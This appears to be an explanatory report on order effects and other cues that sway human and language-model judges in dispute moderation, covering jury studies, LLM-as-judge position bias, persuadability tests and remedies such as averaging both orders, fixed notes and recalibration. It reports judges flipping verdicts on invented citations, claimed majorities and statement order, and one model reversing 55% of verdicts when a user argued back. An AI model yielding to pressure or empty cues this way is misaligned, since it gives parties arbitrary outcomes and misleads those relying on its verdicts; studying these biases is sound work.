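In *Order of Presentation at Trial* (1972), Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli distinguished the order of the two sides from the order of evidence within each side's case. They found a recency effect between the sides, meaning that the side presenting second had an advantage. The side presenting first did better when it built up to its strongest evidence than when it opened with it.

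Pennington and Hastie (1988), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, studied only the order within each side's case. Mock jurors heard each side's evidence from a murder trial in either story order (the order of events) or witness order (the order of testimony in court). Of these jurors, 78% voted guilty when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, compared with 31% when only the defense's was. The figure was 59% when both sides used story order and 63% when neither did.

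Rearranging the same evidence made a very large difference, 47 points, but some of it may not be error. Pennington and Hastie argue that jurors build a story from the evidence and choose the verdict that fits it. Jurors who heard the events in order may have noticed real connections that the other jurors missed. A tester who swaps two statements should therefore keep the sentences within each one in their original order.

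*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on people, though only indirect evidence on order. In the study, 369 people read a debate about a detective story between two language models, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and then tried to identify the culprit. In some debates, the researchers had one side's argument rewritten to exploit anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever information comes first. Verdicts moved about 9 percentage points toward that side, but the 95% interval ran from about −2 to 20, so the shift could be due to chance. The study was not designed to show whether speaking first helps. The same side spoke first in every version of a story, so any advantage for first speakers could come from the stories themselves.

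### How updating step by step produces recency

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed the belief-adjustment model to explain why some experiments find primacy and others recency. A person starts with a belief and adjusts it after each piece of evidence. In the version for judging whether a claim is true, the new belief is

S(new) = S(old) + w × s

S is the belief, from 0 to 1, and s is the strength of the evidence, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The weight w depends on the current belief. For supporting evidence, w is proportional to 1 − S, which is how far the belief can still rise. For opposing evidence, w is proportional to S, which is how far the belief can still fall. The full model multiplies each weight by a sensitivity between 0 and 1, which is 1 in this example.

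Suppose a reviewer starts with a belief of 0.50 that the owner is right. The scanned order form has a strength of +0.6, and the customer's timed message has a strength of −0.5.

1. The reviewer reads the form first. The belief rises by 0.50 × 0.6 to 0.80.
2. The reviewer then reads the message. The belief falls by 0.80 × 0.5 to 0.40, and the verdict goes to the customer.
3. If the message comes first instead, the belief falls by 0.50 × 0.5 to 0.25.
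4. The form then raises it by 0.75 × 0.6 to 0.70, and the verdict goes to the owner.

In both orders, the document that comes last decides the case. The higher the belief after the first document, the more the second can lower it. With these weights, the final beliefs in the two orders differ by the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, whatever the reviewer believed at the start. The recency effect is therefore largest when both sides have strong evidence. A reviewer who multiplied the odds by likelihood ratios would reach the same belief in either order.

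The model makes a different prediction for people who judge only at the end. If the evidence is short and simple, they tend to take the first item as an anchor and adjust it once for everything else, which produces primacy. If the evidence is complex, they cannot hold it all in mind, so they update as they go, which again produces recency. In a long series, their attention may flag, which favors primacy.

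This flexibility lets the model fit many results but also makes it hard to refute, because a researcher can decide afterwards that a task was complex. A better test would fix the response format in advance. A platform could ask one group of reviewers for a rating after each statement and another group for a single verdict at the end. The model predicts a stronger recency effect in the first group.

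### Last speaker and last option

A language model can favor a side because it spoke last or because it comes last in the list of possible answers. Liu, Liu and He (2024) separated these two effects in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*. They used written debates from debate.org whose winners the audience had chosen by vote, and balanced their sample so that the side that spoke last had won half the time.

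When the two sides were labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the side that spoke last in 816 of 1,284 debates, or 64%. With three other pairs of labels, the figure was 63–67%. GPT-3.5 also favored whichever side came second in the list of answers, and GPT-4 showed both tendencies.

The labels could have a larger effect. When "1" meant the side supporting the motion and "−1" meant the side opposing it, GPT-3.5 chose "−1" in 76% of debates. A tester who swaps two statements should therefore balance the labels as well.

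The last speaker in a real debate can answer everything the other side has said, so GPT-3.5 may have preferred the last speaker partly because of better content. But the audience read the same closing arguments and chose the last speaker only half the time in this sample. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gives less detail but better separates order from content, since its LLM judges sometimes kept choosing A after the arguments had swapped places. Both studies tested models that are now more than two years old.

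### Persuadable, but not unduly

The most detailed test on legal disputes is in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which argues that a fair hearing requires a judge whom both parties have some chance of persuading. Judges are bad if they never change their minds in response to a good argument, or if they always agree with the latest argument or the better advocate.

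They deliberately chose hard cases, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal for England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. At least one judge had dissented in each case, which they took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree. The language models GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments.

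Twenty judge configurations read the facts with one argument for each party, always from different advocates. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so GPT-5.1 counts twice. Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so a judge unaffected by the quality of advocacy should let each of them win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from an even split between two advocates as

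p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins, and n is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, p₂ is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. p₂ ranges from 0, for an even split, to 0.5, when one advocate always wins. Across all pairs of advocates, the judges' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair won about 58–70% of the time. In the pair with the largest gap in wins under each judge, the more successful advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

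Because the measure ignores which advocate is ahead, chance alone produces a positive score. With about 100 cases per pair, a judge who decided by coin toss would score about 0.04 on average. All the judges scored significantly higher than that, which may be good or bad depending on how much a judge should respond to argument. Since the cases have no agreed answer, we cannot tell from the score whether the better advocate deserved to win.

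A low score could also come from either a judge with firm views or one that cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis first asked each judge to decide on the facts alone, then showed it the facts with an argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro with its larger thinking budget changed its verdict in 7% of trials, and GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning did so in 17%. GPT-5-nano at minimal reasoning changed its verdict in 82%, yet it had the lowest persuadability score when two advocates competed, so it seems to have been easy to sway but poor at comparing arguments.

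The conversational format could also make a judge change its verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger thinking budget changed 11% of its verdicts when it simply read the opposing argument, but 55% when a user made that argument in reply to its earlier verdict. A platform that lets the losing party argue with an AI moderator after the decision might therefore give that party an unfair advantage. The risk depends on the model, since GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to change its verdict when the argument came as a reply.

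### When the parties swap places

Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the cases that set GPT-4o against GPT-5.1, the pair with the largest difference in success. The winner changed in 11–58% of cases, depending on the judge.

The table shows eight of the twenty configurations. The published percentages are consistent with 116 cases per judge, so we can calculate how the changed cases divide. The last column estimates how often a judge would reach a different verdict if given the same case again, based on its consistency when given the facts without any arguments.

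| Judge | Winner changed | First party won | Changed cases: first position won / second position won | Estimated change on a repeat, without arguments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (larger thinking budget) | 11% | 51% | 8 / 5 | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 17% | 51% | 11 / 9 | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger thinking budget) | 18% | 44% | 3 / 18 | 3–6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (thinking) | 22% | 41% | 2 / 23 | 11–20% |
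| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24% | 57% | 22 / 6 | 12–21% |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 26% | 41% | 4 / 26 | 6–11% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 41% | 11 / 33 | 29–41% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 58% | 51% | 35 / 32 | 28–40% |

More than half of GPT-5-nano's verdicts changed when the parties swapped places. Verdicts decided by coin toss would change about half the time, so the model was hardly judging the cases on their merits. Counting only how often the first party won would miss this problem, because the first and second parties won equally often.

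Suttle and Lillis report that eight judges significantly favored one position. Their table supports only seven, because the result for the eighth, Gemini, is close to an even split. Two of the seven favored the first party and five favored the second.

However, their test also misses some biases. It counts every verdict, including those in cases where the same party won in both orders. Those verdicts always divide evenly between the two positions, so only the cases where the winner changed with the order can reveal a preference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 18 of the 21 changed cases went to whichever party came second. The published test gives p = 0.057 for this judge, while a sign test on the changed cases gives about 0.002. By the sign test, about 12 of the 20 configurations show a preference at the 5% level, before any correction for the number of tests.

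The comparison with chance is weaker because the judges saw no arguments in the consistency test. The test therefore doesn't measure how often they would change a verdict on an exact repeat of the full case, where two competing arguments might make them more or less consistent. Gemini's 11% is no higher than the baseline would predict, so there is little sign that order affected its verdicts.

Reversing the arguments also reversed the order in which the request named the parties when it asked who should win. A judge that favored the second party might therefore have been responding to the later argument or the later name.

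### Legal content and rhetorical form

A judge may side with the better advocate because of the legal content of the argument or because of its rhetorical form. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the two by giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If judges reward content, the summary should make weaker advocates more successful and bring their results closer to those of stronger ones.

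The scores fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but no difference was significant. In a more direct test, each of two advocates argued against a copy of itself, with the summary on one side only. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, won 56–68% of the time with the summary, and GPT-5.1 won 51–59%. Only one of the eight results was significant on its own, but the consistent direction suggests that content plays at least a small part.

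Suttle and Lillis also compared the three legal systems, because models probably know US law best and Irish law least. Persuadability was higher in the US cases than in the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. They take this as a sign that the judges respond to legal substance. But they had also suggested that a judge who knows the law should be harder to persuade, which would make persuadability lower in the US cases. With only five cases from each system, the difference might also come from the cases themselves.

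Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, barely more than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges seem to respond to something that the graduates did not value, but the graduates disagreed too often to be a good standard for comparison.

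The number of arguments also affected some judges. The side with more arguments won 55–59% of the time when the four Qwen configurations judged, but only 43–45% when the two Gemini 3 Pro configurations did. More arguments can contain more substance, so the judges may not have been responding to the number itself, but the results show that the same long submission could help a party with one judge and hurt it with another.

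### A smaller effect in newer LLM judges

Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in 439 pairs and compared how often the verdict changed with how often it changed on an exact repeat. The legal study lacks this baseline. All figures in the table are per 100 verdicts.

| Judge | Type | Changed after the swap | Excess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older LLM judge | 41 | 37 | 32 to 42 |
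| GPT-4o | Older LLM judge | 26 | 21 | 17 to 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 LLM judge | 15 | 6 | 2 to 9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 LLM judge | 15 | 6 | 2 to 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 LLM judge | 7 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 LLM judge | 5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2026 LLM judge | 4 | 1 | −1 to 3 |
| Tev1 4B | Typed decision model | 24 | 24 | 20 to 29 |
| Kev 4B | Typed decision model | 19 | 19 | 15 to 23 |
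| Clef Flash | Typed decision model | 19 | 19 | 16 to 23 |
| Solar Decide | Typed decision model | 24 | 15 | 11 to 20 |
| Clef | Typed decision model | 14 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| D1 | Typed decision model | 13 | 12 | 9 to 16 |
| Jev | Typed decision model | 10 | 8 | 6 to 11 |
| Perplexity Decider | Typed decision model | 8 | 8 | 5 to 10 |

The two older LLM judges had a large position bias. None of the 2026 LLM judges showed a position bias by the 5-point standard, although the intervals for Claude Haiku and Qwen do not rule out a modest effect. All eight typed decision models showed one by that standard, even though every judge had instructions to ignore the order.

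A model with a small excess can still give unstable verdicts. Qwen3.8-27B and Clef, a decision model built on it, changed almost the same share of verdicts after the swap (14.8% and 13.9%). Clef has the larger excess because it never changed a verdict on a plain repeat, while Qwen changed about 9%. An arbitrary loss is just as bad for a party to a single dispute whether order or chance caused it, but the difference matters to a platform because order could favor the same side every time.

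One possible reason why the legal study found larger effects than the newer LLM judges show here is that its cases were closer. In a test by Li, Miao and colleagues, which Lukassen and colleagues cite, reversing the order of two answers changed 46% of the verdicts that Jev had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 it had given with 0.9 or more. Cases that divided appellate judges should produce many such low-probability verdicts. But the answer pairs were not all easy either, since the 2026 LLM judges chose the preferred answer only 72–80% of the time.

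The models also differ. In the legal study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 18% of its verdicts after the swap and strongly favored the second party. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed 7% of its verdicts on the answer pairs and favored neither position. Progress between versions could explain the gap, but so could the easier task, because no judge was tested on both.

Different baselines account for another part of the gap. The legal study's 11–58% includes verdicts that would have changed anyway, while the excess leaves them out. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, chance might explain all of the changes. Chance could not explain why 23 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 25 changed verdicts went to the second party, because it should favor both positions equally. The instructions also differed, since the legal judges received no warning about order.

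A researcher could test which explanation is right by giving the 2026 judges the fifteen legal cases twice in the same order and once in reverse. If the excess stayed small, newer models would be the likely reason. If it rose, the answer pairs had probably been too easy to reveal the bias.

### How a transformer comes to weight position

Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each word, a transformer calculates how much information to draw from other words, a process called attention, and it repeats this in many layers. In most models that write text, a word can draw only on itself and the words before it. If the complaint comes first, the model processes the owner's reply in light of the complaint but not the complaint in light of the reply, although the verdict can draw on both.

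A simplified calculation shows how this restriction can favor the first statement. The complaint, the reply and the final question are treated as three blocks, and in each layer every block draws equally on itself and each earlier block. After one layer, the question contains one third of each block, while the reply is already half complaint. The question draws on all three blocks again in the second layer, so its shares become 61% complaint, 28% reply and 11% question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze this tendency mathematically in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* and find that it grows with the number of layers.

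Other parts of the design have the opposite effect and favor whatever comes just before the verdict. A transformer needs some way to represent word order, and several common methods weaken attention between distant words. *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu et al., 2023) found signs of both tendencies, as models answered questions best when the relevant document came at the beginning or end of a long input.

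These mechanisms explain why position can matter, but not which side it will favor. GPT-3.5 favored the last speaker in the 2024 debates but strongly favored the first answer in the 2026 rerun. Qwen3.8-27B moved 6–8 points toward the first answer, while Clef, which has the same base model, moved 7–9 points toward the second. Training and the form of the request must therefore affect the direction. The small excesses of the 2026 LLM judges suggest that the architecture does not make a large bias inevitable.

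The cause in typed decision models is unknown. As with claimed majorities, these models differ from LLM judges in several ways at once. Asking an LLM judge for its verdict without an explanation would help separate the effects of those differences here too.

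## Reducing the effect and testing again

The simplest way to stop a cue from changing a verdict is to hide the cue from the moderator. If that would remove too much information, a platform can offset the cue's effect, change how the moderator works, or add more moderators. After any of these steps, the platform has to test again, because a remedy can also make verdicts worse.

### Removing the cue

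A platform can often remove a cue with a few lines of code, and this works equally well for people and models. The main risk is removing useful evidence along with the cue.

| Step | Evidence it may destroy | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Strip citations | A genuine rule or document that bears on the dispute | Open each source and show the moderator the relevant passage |
| Hide vote counts | Independent judgments by earlier reviewers | Hide the count until the moderator has voted, then combine the votes |
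| Call the parties A and B | Roles that matter, for example if a rule applies only to merchants | State the roles when a rule depends on them, and assign the letters at random |
| Put both statements into one form | The order of events, and details that fit no field | Let the parties fill in the form themselves, with space for a free account |

Checking citations takes more work than stripping them, but it distinguishes the bakery owner's empty link from a scan of the order form. The moderator should see the cited passage rather than a "checked" label, because the label could itself increase trust in the citation. One moderator on Dianping trusted a citation more because AI advice seemed to have verified it.

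A platform can hide the vote count while people are voting and still add up the votes at the end. The votes are better evidence if voters have not copied one another.

A common form could help the customer, who has less practice than the merchant at writing a case. Having the parties fill it in is safer than having a language model rewrite their statements, because the model may change more than the style. Splitting the decision into parts is less promising. Lukassen and colleagues asked typed decision models about six criteria separately, such as accuracy and helpfulness, and averaged the answers. The cues flipped 11.3% of verdicts this way, compared with 10.9% when the models answered one question. Asking about the criteria separately also cost two to six times as much for most models. The cue affected nearly every criterion in the same direction, so averaging did not remove its effect.

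Lukassen and colleagues recommend removing claimed majorities, popularity counts and model names when the task does not need them, but they did not test whether this improves verdicts. Testing only the removed cue would not show whether it does. Once the platform deletes the citation, the two versions of the dispute are identical, so the excess will be about zero however good or bad the moderator is.

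### Judging in both orders

One statement has to come first, but a platform can cancel the effect of order by having the moderator judge the dispute in both orders and averaging the results. Each statement is then in each position once, so neither party gains from its place. Suppose a model gives the bakery owner a 58% chance of being right when the complaint comes first and 36% when his reply does. The average is 47%, so the verdict goes to the customer.

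Lukassen and colleagues did this with 439 pairs of answers.

| Typed decision model | Same verdict in both orders | Accuracy in one order | Accuracy after averaging | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tev1 4B | 75% | 65.6% | 69.5% | +3.8 (0.6 to 7.2) |
| Solar Decide | 75% | 66.7% | 69.0% | +2.4 (−0.6 to 5.4) |
| Clef Flash | 81% | 64.9% | 67.2% | +2.3 (−0.5 to 5.0) |
| D1 | 87% | 75.2% | 77.3% | +2.2 (−0.3 to 4.7) |
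| Clef | 86% | 75.2% | 77.0% | +1.8 (−0.7 to 4.6) |
| Jev | 90% | 77.7% | 78.9% | +1.2 (−0.6 to 3.2) |
| Perplexity Decider | 92% | 74.9% | 75.2% | +0.2 (−1.6 to 2.1) |
| Kev 4B | 81% | 64.7% | 64.5% | −0.2 (−3.0 to 2.5) |

Only Tev1's gain is clearly above zero. Averaging the two orders can change accuracy only when they produce opposite verdicts. One of those verdicts must be right, and averaging keeps the more confident one, but in close cases that choice is often little better than a guess. The stronger reason to average is that it stops a fixed order from favoring one side.

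Averaging over both orders doubles the cost, but this matters little for a cheap model like Jev, where the cost of a thousand judgments would rise from about 4.5 US cents to 9 cents. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, an LLM judge, it would rise from about $7.30 to $14.60. The 2026 LLM judges also have much less order bias to remove. With a human panel, the platform can show each order to half of the members.

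Many moderators give only a verdict, so there is nothing to average when the two statement orders produce different verdicts. The platform can then send the case to a second moderator. This would happen in a quarter of all cases with Tev1 and about one in twelve with Perplexity Decider.

A second AI moderator is not an independent check. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and 2026 LLM judges tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts. When swapping the answers changed the verdict of one kind of judge, it also changed the other's 23% of the time, compared with 12% when the first judge's verdict didn't change. When an invented citation was added to the better answer, the figures were 44% and 25%. A person might make different mistakes, and asking for the order form would bring in new evidence.

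Sending every low-confidence verdict for review would also catch only some of the errors. In most of the tests, verdicts with a probability below 0.7 made up about a quarter of all verdicts but about three in five of those that a cue flipped. Review would miss some effects of citations too, since adding an invented citation to the better answer flipped about 14% of the verdicts that typed decision models had given with a probability above 0.9.

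### Changing how the moderator works

If the cue has to stay in view, the platform can try to change how moderators respond to it. Human moderators may be less swayed by statement order if they know before reading that they will have to justify their decision. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, Tetlock (1983) showed participants evidence from a murder case, with either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first. Some participants learned before reading that they would have to justify their judgment, some learned afterwards, and some did not have to justify it at all. The evidence that came first had more influence than the evidence that came later, except among participants who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their judgment.

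This suggests that a platform should tell reviewers, before showing them the dispute, that they will have to give reasons for their decision. Reviewers who are asked for reasons only after they vote may just defend their first impression. The requirement could also backfire with citations, because "he cited the rules" is an easy reason to defend. Tetlock's experiment tested the effect of order, so its result may not apply to citations.

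Telling people to disregard something they have seen is less reliable. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested sitting judges on hypothetical cases, some of which included information they were legally required to ignore. The judges had difficulty disregarding, among other things, a conversation protected by lawyer–client privilege and a plaintiff's criminal record, even when they had ruled the information inadmissible themselves. They were able to disregard a confession that police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. Since trained judges succeeded only some of the time, a crowd reviewer told to "please ignore the link" is unlikely to do better.

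Instructions have not eliminated order bias in models either. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore order, yet all eight typed decision models still showed the bias. Because no judge was tested without the instruction, its effect is unknown.

#### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

A stricter method is to have the moderator write down the evidence before stating a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on five small open-weight models that compared two summaries of a document. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same meaning, so the judge had little reason to prefer either. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarizing program.

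The researchers compared three procedures:

- The judge gives a verdict and a short explanation.
- The judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then gives a verdict.
- The judge writes notes on the same four criteria and supports each with a quotation. It can't edit the notes afterwards. It then scores both summaries from the notes alone, and the total decides the verdict.

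In one test, the judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped and then saw the correct labels. With the direct verdict, they changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases, depending on the model. With the four criteria, they did so in 76–82% of cases without fixed notes and 5–22% with them.

The criteria alone made the judges more vulnerable to style. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the share of verdicts for it rose by 9–14 percentage points with the criteria, 4–11 with the direct verdict and no more than 2 with fixed notes. A more assertive tone had similar effects. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency give judges more chances to reward a confident tone. A platform that adds only a checklist may therefore make its moderator more biased.

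Ties may explain part of the benefit. Without labels, judges with fixed notes declared the paraphrases tied in 82–94% of cases, and a judge that always declares a tie never changes its verdict. Ties do not explain all of it, because judges given only the criteria also declared them in 71–84% of cases without labels but still changed their verdicts after the correction. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but a platform needs a decision on the customer's review. The main tests do not show whether fixed notes help a judge recognize the better of two different texts.

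Some of the other results are hard to interpret. With the direct verdict, correct labels moved verdicts toward the summary they favored, but reversed labels did not. If the judge simply trusted the labels, both kinds should have moved its verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and did not measure the added cost. In a dispute, the notes would list what each party says happened and the evidence for it. An empty link would then appear as a claim with nothing to quote, although a careless judge could still quote the citation itself as evidence.

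#### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

A platform can also correct the judge's output without changing the judge. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method called CaLLM, which uses comparisons that people have already decided. The judge gives a probability that answer A is better, and a separate program looks for groups of comparisons in which these probabilities are systematically too high or too low. If the judge gives 70% whenever the longer answer comes first, but people prefer that answer only 60% of the time, the program lowers the probability to about 60%.

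The researchers tested the method on five datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, and measured results only on comparisons the program had not learned from. At the median, CaLLM reduced the judge's error by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for answers from particular model families. The other methods, including averaging both orders, reduced these errors by at most 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM also raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average over the uncorrected judge.

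The program can detect some groups without being given them, but it works better with that information. On a large set of user votes, the remaining position error fell from 3.7% to 2.5% when the program was given which answer came first. On RewardBench, a smaller set, averaging over both answer orders left less position error than the basic program did, but not less than the program given the answer order.

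A dispute platform would struggle to supply the data. The remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest dataset, which had about 73,900 comparisons, and 13.4% on the smallest, which had 709. The datasets differ in other ways too, but rare groups are harder to correct when there are few examples. The human decisions also have to be better than the judge's, which rules out past verdicts if earlier moderators rewarded citations.

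The correction also works on group averages, so it does not guarantee that a single verdict will stay the same when the statements swap order. Suppose being shown first raises the owner's probability by 10 points in half of all disputes and lowers it by 10 points in the others. The average error is zero, so the program may correct nothing, but order could still change many verdicts. The researchers did not test citations or claimed majorities.

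### Adding moderators

Several moderators can correct one another's mistakes if they make different ones. If three people each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time. But majority voting also magnifies a bias that all the moderators share. Suppose a citation leads each moderator to back the merchant in 60% of evenly balanced disputes. A panel of three, deciding by majority, would then back the merchant in 65% of these disputes, and a panel of seven in 71%, even if the moderators never talked to one another.

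Discussion might expose the weak citation or spread its influence. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with four language models in *Judging with Many Minds*. One model judged two answers, and another acted as a critic that was encouraged to disagree. The judge then kept or revised its verdict, for up to three rounds. The table shows how often a perturbation left the final verdict unchanged when each model debated a copy of itself.

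| Model | Order swapped: judge alone | Order swapped: after one round | Claimed majority: judge alone | Claimed majority: after one round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 77.2% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 74.6% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4% | 77.3% | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.1% |

Across all the pairings and both sets of answers, the first round lowered this figure by about 9 points for order and 4 for claimed majorities. The figure recovered little or not at all in later rounds. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias.

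The verdicts certainly became less stable, but the study did not run the same debate twice on unchanged texts, so random changes may account for much of the drop. Suppose a judge alone repeats 92% of its verdicts when nothing changes and keeps 80% after a swap, a difference of 12 points. If debate lowers these figures to 80% and 71%, the difference is only 9 points. After correcting for random changes that hide the cue's effect, the bias would be almost the same, at about 14 points before the debate and 15 after it. A critic that argues against whatever the judge has said probably adds to this randomness.

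A meta-judge did better in the same study. Several models judged the answers separately, and a further model either chose the best of their judgments or wrote its own after reading them. The share of verdicts that stayed the same after a perturbation was on average only 1.4 points lower than for a single judge. It was about 2.6 points lower for claimed majorities and not clearly lower for order. Resistance to order improved slightly when the pool had four judges and the meta-judge wrote its own verdict. The meta-judge is therefore mainly a less harmful way of combining opinions, and it requires several judgments per case.

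Ma and colleagues also tested PINE, a model modified to give the same answer in either order. With PINE as GPT-4o-mini's critic, 81.7% of verdicts stayed stable after one round, compared with 66.7% when the critic was a copy of GPT-4o-mini. Adding PINE to a meta-judge's pool of judges made little difference, because the meta-judge chose PINE's judgments less often than chance. PINE ran on an older model, so the meta-judge may have been right to choose the others more often.

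#### How a small lean becomes a consensus

In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had six copies of one model discuss which of two answers was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. The study examined a model's preference for its own writing rather than any of the three cues, but the process could be similar. At temperatures below about 0.5, where word choice has little randomness, a modest initial preference became a shared verdict within one or two rounds, and agreement with human judgments fell. At higher temperatures, the group was less likely to settle on the biased answer.

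Okawa explains this with an equation that physicists use for magnets. Let m be the share of models that back A minus the share that back B. The next round's value is

m(next) = tanh[(J × m + h) ÷ T]

Here J is how strongly the models follow one another, h is each model's own lean toward A, and T is the amount of randomness. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1.

Suppose J is 1, h is only 0.05, and the group starts evenly divided. With T at 0.5, support for A rises to 55% in the first round, then to 65%, 80% and 93%, and settles at about 98%. With T at 2, it never rises above 53%. The shift between these two outcomes happens around J = T. When J is larger than T, each round of agreement produces more agreement than randomness can undo. The equation assumes a very large group, and with six models the transition is more gradual.

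Raising the temperature is a poor remedy for a platform because it makes each verdict more arbitrary. Okawa also found that mixing different kinds of models made a biased consensus less likely, which seems more useful. A platform should still collect each moderator's verdict before any discussion, to see whether the discussion changed the result and in which direction.

### A retest on fresh disputes

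A remedy may work only on the disputes used to choose or adjust it, so the tester needs different disputes to test it. The old and new moderators should both judge these disputes, because an apparent improvement might otherwise come from easier cases.

The retest should report excess, direction and accuracy together. A moderator that always backs the customer has no excess and no net shift, yet is right only half the time if customers are right half the time. The retest should also include a version with real evidence, such as the order form, to check that good reasons can still persuade the moderator.

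Suppose a platform has 1,000 fresh disputes whose true answers are known. Each moderator judges every dispute twice with the neutral sentence, once with an empty citation in its place, and once with a document that supports the correct party. The empty citation is on the correct party's side in half of the disputes. The platform tries one remedy that makes the moderator finalize its notes before giving a verdict, and another that tells it to disregard anything the parties cite or attach.

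| Result | Old moderator | Notes first | Disregard instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same verdict on a plain repeat | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Same verdict with the empty citation | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Excess | 16 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| Net shift toward the citing party | +10 points | +1 point | 0 points |
| Accuracy with the neutral sentence | 72% | 73% | 71% |
| Accuracy with the empty citation | 65% | 72% | 71% |
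| Accuracy with the real document | 90% | 89% | 74% |

Before the retest, the platform decided that a remedy would pass if the whole 95% interval for the excess was below 5 points and accuracy with real documents fell by no more than 3 points. If repeat changes and citation changes occur independently, the interval for the excess with the notes runs from about 0 to 4 points. Accuracy with real documents fell by 1 point, and if the old and new verdicts differ in 50 of the 1,000 disputes, the interval for that change runs from about −2.4 to +0.4 points. The notes therefore pass. With only 400 disputes, the interval for the excess would have reached 5 points, so the result would have been unclear.

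The disregard instruction fails because the moderator also ignores the order form, and accuracy with real documents falls by 16 points. A test of empty citations alone would make it look like the better remedy, because it has the smaller excess and no net shift.

The effect on overall accuracy depends on the platform's mix of cases. If 30% of disputes contained a useful document, 20% contained an empty citation and the rest contained neither, overall accuracy would rise by about 1.6 points with the notes and fall by about 4.1 points with the instruction.

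The retest should also cover claimed consensus and statement order, even if the remedy was meant only for citations. Written notes might, for example, give more space to whichever statement the moderator reads first. The platform should repeat the test when it changes the model, the instructions or the layout of the request, and after parties have had time to adapt. If merchants can no longer win disputes with empty links, they may start to claim that everyone agrees with them.
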